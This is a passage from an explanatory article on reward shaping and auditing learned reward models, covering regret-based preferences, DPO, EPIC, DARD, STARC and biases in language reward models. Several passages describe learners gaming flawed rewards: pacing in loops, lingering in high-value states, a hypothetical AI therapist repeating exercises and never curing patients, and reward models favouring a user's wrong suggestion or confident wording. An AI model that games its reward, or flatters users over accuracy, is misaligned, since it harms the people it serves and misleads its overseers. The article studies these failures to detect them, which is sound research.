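and the right-hand side is the optimal advantage. So a reward model can contain what is often the ideal shaping term without anyone having designed it. In tests on 100 grid worlds, a simple learner learned faster from the learned scores than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues point out that training is unnecessary if the scores really are optimal advantages, since an agent can just take the highest-scoring action in each state.

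### When the best score in a state is not zero

Real training only approximates the optimal advantage. An error that adds the same constant to every step's score is especially hard to avoid, because comparisons between segments of equal length come out the same whatever the constant is.

If the learned scores in the corridor are all 0.2 too high, a step right earns 0.2, and steps left from cells 1 and 2 earn 0.03 and 0.01. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state still walks to the goal. But a learner that maximises its return from cell 1 will pace between cells 1 and 2 forever, because pacing returns 1.1 and walking to the goal returns only 0.38. A negative constant has the opposite effect and makes any ending more attractive. If the scores are 1.5 too low and there is a worthless exit beside cell 1, the learner will take the exit, because that returns −2.4 and walking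 to the goal returns −2.85.

Loops matter because they let a small error accumulate. Without discounting, a learner does best by never finishing if any loop has a positive total score, and by finishing if every loop has a negative total. Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds with artificial regret-based preferences. They compared agents that took the highest-scoring action with agents that treated the scores as rewards. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the best loop's total predicted which agent would do better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

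Most runs were therefore unharmed, which may help explain why the usual method works as well as it does. But Knox and colleagues could not say what determines whether the best loop has a positive or negative total, so a designer has to check the sign for each reward model.

Knox and colleagues partly fixed this by including training segments that continue past the end of an attempt, with a reward of 0 for every step after the end. The constant then no longer cancels. This moved the best score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Subtracting the best score in each state from all the scores there would make the best score exactly 0, but they advise against this because the scores might be true rewards. In the corridor, doing this to the true reward would leave a learner in cell 1 with no reason to prefer the goal to pacing between cells 0 and 1.

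### Learning the value of a place

Marklund and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar account of how people choose. They assume that people judge a segment by adding its rewards to the value of the state where it ends. When two segments start in the same state and transitions are deterministic, this assumption predicts the same choices as regret, because the value of the starting state cancels.

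The difference is that the reward model in their analysis scores states rather than actions, so it can't subtract the value of the state the learner has just left. They prove that, with enough comparisons of single steps, it learns the value function plus a constant. A learner is then rewarded for staying in a promising state, as the agent on the ladder was. Gao and colleagues' process reward had the same fault.

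Their example has three states, which we can call waiting, halfway and goal. Suppose a waiting agent that tries to move on has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding at each step. Each step spent halfway gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100 and sends the agent back to waiting. The best policy averages 0.97 per step. Relative to waiting, the value of being halfway is about 97 and the value of being at the goal is about 99. If those values are used as rewards, staying halfway forever earns about 97 per step, while completing the cycle earns about 2. The trained agent therefore stays halfway, and its true reward averages −1 per step, the lowest possible.

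A small amount of this error can make the wrong behavior earn more reward. If the learned reward is correct except that being halfway scores 5 instead of −1, staying there earns 5 per step, while completing the cycle earns only 1.03. Marklund and colleagues expect this sensitivity when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and it is easy to stay in other states that have high value but low reward.

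Scoring actions doesn't remove the danger if both segments in every comparison start in the same state. Labellers' choices between single steps would then fit Q* as well as they fit the optimal advantage, because Q* is the optimal advantage plus the value of the current state, which both steps share. With Q* as the reward in the corridor, pacing from cell 1 returns about 8.6 and walking to the goal returns 1.8. Ruling this out requires comparisons between segments that start in different states. Another approach is to include the labellers' expectations in the formula for their choices. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that a learner can then infer people's goals even if their beliefs about the future are wrong.

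### What comparisons can and cannot settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an unlimited supply of comparisons would reveal if people chose by partial return. Their answer depends on what people compare and on whether their choices are noisy:

| Comparisons | What stays undetermined |
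|---|---|
| Noisy, between segments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy, between whole attempts | Rewards for steps no attempt can reach, and any potential-based term whose potential is the same in every starting state |
| Noise-free, between segments | In some environments, the relative sizes of rewards |

Noise in people's preferences helps because it carries information about the size of reward differences. If people prefer a single step to an empty segment 73% of the time, the formula implies a reward of 1 for that step. Without noise, preferences show only the order of the rewards. In an example from Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper, a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. Everyone ranks winning first, the safe action second and losing last, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize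 is 11.

When people compare whole attempts, a potential-based term adds the same amount to both returns, so training may settle on any of many shaped versions of the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity doesn't matter for finding the best behaviour in the states an attempt can reach. Noisy comparisons of segments of any length remove the ambiguity. If people choose by partial return, a shaping term in the fitted reward would make it worse at predicting their choices, so any shaping term that appears there is an error.

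Even unlimited data of this kind cannot always settle which account of people's choices is correct. If the best score in every state is 0, the scores equal their own optimal advantages, so both accounts predict the same choices. The penalty of 0.19 for stepping left from cell 2 could then mean that people dislike that step, or only that it leads away from the goal. The difference matters if the environment changes, for example if a new passage makes stepping left the quickest way to the goal. A penalty that was only guidance would then be out of date, and a learner that still received it might avoid the better route.

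### A reward model that scores whole responses

A language reward model usually gives one score to a complete response. Developers then train the language model to get high scores while staying close to a *reference policy*, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For a prompt x, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

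Here y is a response, π is the policy being trained, and π_ref is the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a derivation of the best policy. First define a candidate:

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

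Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi_r(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Substituting this for r in the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r\big)$$

Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two policies are identical, so the candidate π_r is the unique best policy.

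Now suppose the reward model has an odd preference, which adds d(x, y) to the score. The relative probability of any two responses under the best policy becomes

$$\frac{\pi_{r+d}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{r+d}(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_r(y_1|x)}{\pi_r(y_2|x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{d(x,y_1) - d(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy stays the same only if, for each prompt, d has one value across all the responses that the reference policy could write. The 1999 theorem gives the same answer if we treat the whole response as one action that ends the attempt. The final potential has to be 0, so the only shaping term left is −Φ(x).

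A preference for one wording over another is therefore never policy-invariant shaping in this setting. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but one mentions a goblin and scores 0.1 higher for it. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the best policy writes the goblin answer 73% of the time. If the difference is 0.5, that rises to more than 99%. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would write only top-scoring responses, so a small preference might not matter on prompts where one answer scores far above the others, but it would still decide between answers that were otherwise tied.

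The preference can't be shaping under the regret account either. With only one action to take, a response's regret is the best available score minus its own score. The best available score depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this makes the accounts effectively the same when people compare single responses.

A reviewer doesn't need to worry about score differences between prompts. If a reward model scores every answer to a medical question two points lower than a comparable answer about cooking, the best policy is the same as it would be without that gap. Only differences between responses to the same prompt are evidence of a preference that training could pass on.

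### The two defences that remain

One argument for keeping a reward model's preference for a certain wording is that people want that wording. This is true of many style preferences, since clear writing is part of what makes an answer good. The argument needs evidence that people still prefer the wording when the rest of the answer is the same, not just that the wording was common in the answers they chose. For example, confident answers might be right more often in the training data, so a reward model that can't check facts could predict people's choices better by scoring confidence higher. A language model trained on that score can then learn to sound more confident without getting more answers right.

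The other defence is that the preference helps a particular learner, as the thirst penalty helped the simulated animal. A small model that rarely solves a problem might find more correct answers if its reward favours writing out the working. This is plausible, but it depends on the learner and how it is trained, so the claim needs a training run to support it. Leaving the preference in place is also risky, because the formula for the best policy shows that the closer training gets to the optimum, the more fully the policy will reflect the preference, whether or not it still helps.

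### Conversations and scores for each step

Guidance has more room in a conversation, where a labeller may prefer a clarifying question because it could lead to a better answer on the next turn, even though it doesn't solve the user's problem. Knox and colleagues point out that the usual method trains each response as though nothing came after it, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward for that turn alone. The method makes sense if the score is an optimal advantage, which already takes later turns into account.

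A reward amount that depends only on the prompt is harmless for a single response, but it causes trouble if developers add up the scores over a whole conversation, because later prompts depend on what the model said earlier. For example, if a reward model gives one extra point to every reply to a cheerful user, the model being trained can earn more by cheering users up or by keeping cheerful users talking. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on a reward learned from therapists' transcripts. If the reward model gives credit each time a patient briefly resists a compulsion, the AI therapist can do best by repeating short exercises and never curing anyone.

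Developers can safely give guidance across turns if they use the potential-based form. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the potential can depend on the whole history before each action, as long as the usual conditions on the final potential and the discount hold.

The same form works within a single response. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) describes writing as a series of decisions, where the state is the text so far and each action adds a *token*, a word or part of a word. A potential-based term can then move reward from the end of the response to earlier tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on a model that estimates length token by token. This potential gives the learner feedback on progress without making shorter responses worth more overall. The paper assumes that the potential stays fixed during training, although Devlin and Kudenko's result suggests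 that a changing one could also be safe.

Spreading a score over tokens does not remove a bad preference from it. *RED* (2024) derives token rewards from a reward model already trained on human judgements of whole responses. If each token's reward is the change it makes to that model's score, the rewards add up to the final score minus the prompt's score. If the final score includes 0.5 for a goblin, the total does too.

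When a reward model gives several scores per response, a reviewer can add up what the odd preference contributes across all steps, applying the learner's discount. If the total depends only on the prompt, the preference is policy-invariant shaping. Suppose the reward model gives 0.3 for opening with a plan. If later steps subtract the 0.3 however the response continues, the bonus only guides learning. If the 0.3 remains in the total, training will favour plans even where they don't improve the answer.

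## Removing shaping so that a reward function can be read and compared

A reward model that scores single steps gives one number that combines the goal with any guidance it has learned, so a reviewer cannot examine either separately. The combination is confusing even in the three-cell corridor. The goal alone rewards only the last step, but after adding shaping with the cell number as the potential, that step gives −1 and the other steps right give 0.9 and 0.8. Both rewards rank all policies identically, as do countless others with different potentials, and a learned reward could resemble any of them. A reviewer can therefore look for the simplest reward equivalent to the learned one and read that instead.

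### Reading the network as it stands

An earlier attempt to read learned rewards skipped this step. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) trained networks to predict known rewards and then made *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image where a change most affects the network's output. In one task, an agent walks to a goal block that appears at random in one of two opposite corners. The network receives images from before and after each step, and should output 1 when the agent reaches the goal.

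The map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. This was odd because an agent that reaches the goal covers it up, so only the first image shows where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. They tested this with *counterfactual* inputs, handmade images that the task would never produce. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal, and close to 0 when they put goals in both corners and the agent on one of them.

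The network had learned the wrong rule, but an agent trained on its output in a new grid with two goals did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal now scored about 0 and other steps scored slightly less, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the rule would fail badly in a grid with an object that removes the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

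They found something similar in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network responded mostly to the score display. Its predictions became much noisier when they removed the display, but an agent trained on those predictions still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

Saliency maps can therefore suggest what a reward depends on, and counterfactual inputs can confirm it, but neither shows whether the dependence matters. Michaud and colleagues explain that these methods treat all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy, while a small change that swaps the best and second-best states can change it a lot. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) extends the hand-made inputs to whole alternative trajectories, which are closer to what a learner chooses between.

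### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) proposes removing irrelevant differences between reward functions before interpreting them. The user first decides which reward functions count as equivalent. Jenner and Gleave treat reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by potential-based shaping, since these have the same best policies in every environment, provided the potential is 0 wherever an attempt ends.

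The next step is to write the potential as a function with adjustable parameters θ, which can be a table with one number per state or a small neural network:

$$r_\theta = r + \gamma\,\Phi_\theta(s') - \Phi_\theta(s)$$

Here r is the reward under review for a move from s to s′. The method only needs to evaluate r, so it works on any reward model, however its developers trained it.

The user then picks a cost that is low for rewards that are easy to read, and adjusts θ to minimise it. One cost favours *sparse* rewards, which are close to 0 on most steps:

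$$J_{\text{sparse}}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[f\big(r(s,a,s')\big)\big]$$

The other favours *smooth* rewards, which change little from one step to the next:

$$J_{\text{smooth}}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r_t - r_{t+1})\big]$$

Here r_t is the reward for step t. In both costs, f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|), and the average runs over a chosen sample of steps. Finally, the user plots the simplified reward.

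Jenner and Gleave tested this on a ten-by-ten grid where a single goal square gives a reward of 1. They shaped the reward with potentials based on *Manhattan distance* (the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal), on the negative of that distance, and on random numbers. Minimising either |x| or log(1 + |x|) recovered something close to the original sparse reward each time. Both also recovered a denser reward that favoured a diagonal path to the goal, and the choice between them made very little difference.

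The simplest equivalent reward is not always the one the designer wrote. In the corridor, the average size over the five moves is 0.96 for the shaped reward and 0.2 for the original goal reward. But the sparsity cost with f(x) = |x| is lowest for the optimal advantages, whose average size is 0.07. A reviewer who ran the method here would see two small penalties for stepping left and no reward for reaching the goal. A larger grid has many more wrong moves to penalise, which is probably why the sparse goal reward did better in the experiments. Jenner and Gleave recommend minimising several costs and showing the user all the results, which would help in cases like this.

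### Learned rewards stayed noisy

The method worked much less well on learned rewards. In the same grids, Jenner and Gleave trained some rewards on simulated preferences and others on expert demonstrations. After simplification, the rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy, although the goal tended to be somewhat easier to see. Those learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference.

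They also tried Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car. It has infinitely many possible steps, so they plotted the reward over time during expert attempts. They trained one reward model on preferences based on the true reward and another on preferences based on a shaped version, to imitate people who give credit for progress. Simplification made both models' plots easier to read, especially for the one trained on the shaped version, but much of the noise remained.

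Jenner and Gleave took the remaining noise as a sign that the models had learned real errors, not just a complicated but valid shaping of the true reward. The noise could also mean that the method failed to find the right potential. They checked this in Mountain Car by disguising the true reward with known potentials, and the method recovered simple rewards without noise. Such a failure is even less likely in the grids, where the potential had a separate number for every square. With f(x) = |x|, the sparsity loss then has no false minima where the search could get stuck.

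The leftover noise is therefore good evidence of error, but it doesn't show how much the error matters. The grid plots weighted every possible move equally, including moves that probably never appeared in the demonstrations and that a trained agent might never make.

Simplification helps a reviewer most when they are trying to explain a specific oddity in a reward function. The corridor's penalty for reaching the goal disappears in both natural candidates for the simplified reward, the goal reward and the optimal advantages, so shaping fully explains it. If a learned reward still favours one corner of a room under every potential, shaping can't explain the preference. It could still be a real goal, a nudge that helps a limited learner, or a mistake.

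Jenner and Gleave note that their choice of which rewards to treat as equivalent can be too broad and so can mislead, because rewards with the same best policies can train differently. In the lava experiment described earlier, an agent with straight-line shaping died far more often early in training, and simplifying its reward would have hidden the cause.

An equivalence test based on potential shaping can also be too narrow if the environment will never change. Suppose the corridor's sticky door opens on one try in ten. A reward of 1 when it opens has the same expected value as a reward of 0.1 for every try, so the two rewards lead to the same behaviour, but potential shaping can't turn one into the other. Skalse and colleagues call this change *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average the same. A reviewer who treats such rewards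 as equivalent can simplify more, but the equivalence ends if someone repairs the door, because opening it then earns 1 under the first reward and still earns 0.1 under the second.

The method does not seem to have become a standard tool. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it as its example of evaluating a reward by converting it to a more readable form. In August 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still listed automated checks for potential-based structure among promising problems for future work.

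### EPIC, a distance that ignores shaping

If the reviewer has a second reward to compare with, they can measure the difference directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward into a *canonical form*, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

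$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are random states and actions, with S and S′ drawn independently from the same distribution. If a potential lowers the reward for leaving s, it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the effect. The other terms cancel the effects of the potential at s′ and of the average potential.

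EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a sample of moves, and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward changes nothing.

The corridor is small enough to do this by hand. Let all four states, including the goal, be equally likely, and let any jump from a cell into the goal give 1, even the impossible jump from cell 0. Under the goal reward, the average reward for leaving is 0.25 for each cell and 0 for the goal, and the overall average is 0.1875. The canonical value of the step into the goal is

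$$1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0.25 - 0.9 \times 0.1875 = 0.58$$

In the shaped copy, this step gives −1. The average reward for leaving is −1.075 for cell 2 and 0.675 for the goal, and the overall average is 0.1125:

$$-1 + 0.9 \times 0.675 + 1.075 - 0.9 \times 0.1125 = 0.58$$

The other moves agree too:

| Move | Goal reward | Shaped copy | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.19 |
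| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.19 |
| 2 → goal | 1 | −1 | 0.58 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.19 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −1.1 | −0.19 |

The canonical forms are identical, so their correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. Without the conversion, the two rewards have a correlation of −0.39, which gives a distance of 0.83.

Over the same five moves, adding the plain bonus of 1 for moving right gives a reward at an EPIC distance of 0.25 from the goal reward, and an ideal learner with that bonus never finishes. Gleave and colleagues report a distance of 0.27 between two rewards for a small grid that have the same best policy as long as the agent never slips. A distance of about a quarter can therefore mean either a disastrous change in behaviour or no change. EPIC distance does not depend on the environment, so it also includes differences that would matter only in some other environment, such as a slippery version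 of that grid.

### What EPIC guarantees, and for which samples

Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on the true return an agent can lose by following the best policy for R_B instead of the best policy for R_A:

$$G_A(\pi_A^*) - G_A(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

G_A is the return under R_A, and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of that reward. K depends on the sample. It must be large enough that, for every move either best policy might make at any time, K times the move's share of the sample is at least the probability of making that move at that time. If the sample leaves out such a move, no K is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds.

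The guarantee means that the loss shrinks to 0 as the distance does, but the bound is very loose. With a uniform sample, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 2,500 for a grid with 25 cells and four moves. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bound can then multiply the distance by up to 800,000 times ‖R_A‖₂. A reviewer can't use it to decide whether a distance of 0.01 is safe.

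Missing moves are a practical problem as well. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze, identical to the true reward except for a larger payment near one out-of-the-way spot. They measured distances from the true reward using moves by a random agent, an expert and a mixture of the two, and then trained new agents on each reward:

| Reward | Random moves | Expert moves | Mixture | True return after training |
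|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the three learned rewards, the distances predicted training results well, even in a second maze with the wall in a different place. But with random or expert moves, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. Only the mixture revealed the problem with Mirage, because it included agents that got past the wall and then wandered.

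When attempts can end, a reviewer should include the steps after the end in the sample used to compute the EPIC distance. These steps are easy to forget. In the corridor, adding 0.2 to the reward for every step before the end makes pacing forever the best policy from cell 1, but the EPIC distance over the five moves is still 0. If the sample also includes waiting at the goal for a reward of 0, the distance rises to 0.13. Reward models trained on comparisons are prone to this kind of constant error.

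### When the sample contains impossible moves

To compute the canonical form, EPIC needs rewards for jumps between any two states. A hand-written formula usually gives a sensible value for these, but a learned reward has never met them in training. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Their alternative, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment:

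$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels. The last term can involve moves that are not quite possible, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′, but they are much closer to real ones.

In a simulated robot arm task, an agent trained on a reward learned from labels did well, with a true return of 82.3, while an agent trained on a reward learned from preferences did poorly, with 32.8. EPIC wrongly placed the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the label reward. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 for the label reward and 0.064 for the preference reward. DARD's two distances are close despite the large difference in returns, so it seems more useful for ranking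 rewards than for deciding whether one is good enough.

DARD assumes that the environment will behave in deployment as it does in the model. It also works poorly when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, as often happens in robotics with short time steps, because the comparison then depends mostly on noise. Unlike Gleave and colleagues, Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a limit on the return an agent can lose.

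A sample can also contain too few moves for shaping to be fully removed. In a ten-by-ten grid, an agent that moves only to neighbouring squares has fewer than 400 possible moves, while there are at least 10,000 pairs of squares. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) tested EPIC on a constant reward disguised by random potentials, whose canonical value should always be 0. It was 0 when the sample contained every move, but the computed values had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the moves were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing. The researchers propose a distance called SRRD, which bases its averages on the moves in the sample and adds four terms to cancel the shaping that would otherwise remain. SRRD did better than EPIC and DARD in their experiments with sparse samples, though two of its averages can still require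 moves that the sample lacks.

### STARC and its stronger guarantee

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances for a known environment, or at least one that the reviewer can sample from. Each distance puts both rewards into a standard form, divides by their size and measures what difference remains. One way to standardise a reward is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big]$$

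Here π is any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and V^π(s) is its expected return from s. The result measures how much better it is to take action a first than to follow π from the start. The calculation removes shaping and, because it averages over next states, also removes differences like the one between the two rewards for the sticky door.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

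$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

J₁ is the expected return under R₁, and U is a constant for the environment. The upper limit covers any policy change that is an improvement under R₂, not just a switch between best policies, so it also applies to learners that stop early. There is also a matching lower limit, so if the distance is large, some such change would do substantial harm. EPIC's upper limit is weaker because it does not measure the loss relative to the range of returns possible in the environment. EPIC has no lower limit, because two rewards can rank all policies in the same order and still have an EPIC distance above 0.

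Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and the return lost was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. This moderate improvement requires estimating V^π. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that doing so in a large environment can take about as much computing as training a policy, which these distances were supposed to avoid.

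The estimates can also be far off. On a simulated robot arm, the STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was estimated at about 0.9, although the correct value is 0. The opposite of the true reward scored 1.7, and a random reward 1.4. Skalse and colleagues think the noise in the samples adds up, and note that the ranking was still right. A reviewer could make a shaped copy of the reference reward and use its estimated distance as the zero point.

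Even a perfect distance measure can't show that a term is a mistake. The thirst penalty changes how the simulated animal's reward ranks policies, so the reward's STARC distance from the goal is above 0, even though the penalty helped the animal eat more. A distance of 0 is more useful because it means the added terms don't change the ranking of any policy.

### Finding a reward to compare with

EPIC, DARD and STARC measure the distance between two rewards, so to check whether a reward is right, the reviewer needs another one they already trust. Benchmarks usually have one. For a hand-written reward, the reviewer can use the terms that define the goal. If the distance between those terms and the full training reward is 0, the added terms together amount to shaping. For the walking robot, the reviewer would first decide whether a torque penalty belongs to the goal, then compare the term for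 matching the commanded speed with the whole reward.

A learned reward is harder to check, because developers learn rewards when they can't write the goal down, which leaves no reference reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for the reference on a large set of human judgements, or training several reward models by different methods and looking for a cluster that agree. Agreement is some evidence that the models are right, but models trained on the same people's answers can share a mistake.

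A person's rankings can also replace the reference. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) ask a person to rank examples of behaviour and measure how well a reward function's ranking agrees. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the result if all the examples have the same distribution of starting states. In a study using the hungry and thirsty animal task, 11 practitioners chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often with this measure than with the reward functions alone.

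When a language reward model scores whole responses, the only possible shaping is an amount set by the prompt, which can be removed by subtracting the average score of several responses to that prompt. Recent work has therefore returned to examining the network itself. *reward-lens* (2026) traces each score to parts of the model. In the two reward models it examined, the last layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 response pairs, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety or correctness. This result shows where the model calculates the score but doesn't distinguish one preference from another.

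*IR³* (2026) comes closer to what a reviewer needs. It reconstructs a reward as a weighted sum of interpretable features, then flags those that raise the score much more on examples of reward hacking than on ordinary examples. This comparison keeps it from flagging features such as helpfulness, which raise the score on both. The method needs known cases of hacking, so it is less suited to finding a preference that no model has exploited yet.

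## Finding odd preferences in language reward models

A method such as IR³ needs examples of reward hacking to start from, and a reviewer with a new language reward model usually has none. The reviewer first has to find out which features of a response raise its score. If the reward model gives one score to a whole response, an odd preference can't be policy-invariant shaping, so the reviewer then has to ask whether people want it or whether it helps a language model learn. Methods that search for odd preferences weren't meant to answer that, but some provide useful clues.

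### Scoring every possible one-word answer

The bluntest method is to score every possible one-token reply to a prompt. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Gemma 2, which gave a complete ranking of one-token answers.

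Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One put "LOVE" and "felicity" at the top and also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012. Its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other put "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code such as ".assertFalse".

Christian and colleagues also had the models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from Wikipedia. Kendall's correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. The models' correlation with rankings from 12,515 visitors to a voting website averaged only 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. The visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures as they voted, so some of that gap comes from the voting data rather than the models.

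Many of these differences would never affect training. A language model that starts from sensible text won't answer with ".assertFalse", so it doesn't matter which code fragment scores lowest. The reviewer should look at differences between answers that a language model might plausibly give.

Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. When the question was about the greatest thing, scores differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones in eight of the ten models. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, although only five models showed the reversal individually. A few answers, including "sonder" and "depends", scored well on both prompts. One prompt is therefore not enough to establish a model's preference for a word, and testing the opposite question is an easy check.

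Christian and colleagues also report a bias towards common words. More frequent words scored higher in all ten models for "the best thing", in eight for "the greatest" and in seven for "the worst". But positive words are common in English, and once the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect was significant in only two models for "the best thing" and five for "the greatest", compared with eight for "the worst". The evidence for this bias is therefore good for the negative prompt but patchy for the other two.

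The most worrying results concern groups of people. Visitors to the website ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models' average rank for it was about 6,600th. Some models also ranked words such as "homosexuals" near the bottom of the one-word list. Christian and colleagues think labellers rejected many hateful responses that named these groups, and the reward models learned to penalise the names. If so, the models learned a preference the labellers did not intend. A reviewer with the training data could check how often each name appears in rejected and preferred responses, then test whether the model also scores harmless sentences lower when they contain it.

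Some preferences may come from the *base model*, the language model that developers train further to make a reward model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models with the same base ranked tokens somewhat more alike, though the effect was small after accounting for their leaderboard positions. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) followed up by training reward models in controlled experiments, and reached the conclusion in its title. If two reward models in such an experiment learn from the same human choices and only one has a particular preference, the choices alone can't explain it, so it is hard to argue that the labellers asked for it.

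### Changing one thing in a response

One-word answers are very different from what chatbots write. For full responses, a reviewer can make two versions that differ in a single respect and compare their scores. The difference in scores is an estimate of how much the preference adds to the score, and that amount determines how far training will push the best policy towards the higher-scoring version.

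In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models with edits of this kind. To test for length bias, they used school maths problems, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words and the originals 171. If padding doesn't affect a reward model's scores, the model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with and without padding.

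None of the five did. The oldest model did no better than chance with the original answers but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models did the opposite, choosing the correct answer less often once it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overdid it. They intended the models to prefer brevity, but not at the expense of correctness.

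The researchers also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When the correct answer had this phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without the phrase to the same wrong answer with it. This second preference is probably unintended, because it is hard to think of anyone who would want it.

Another test added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward models could otherwise judge correctly. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

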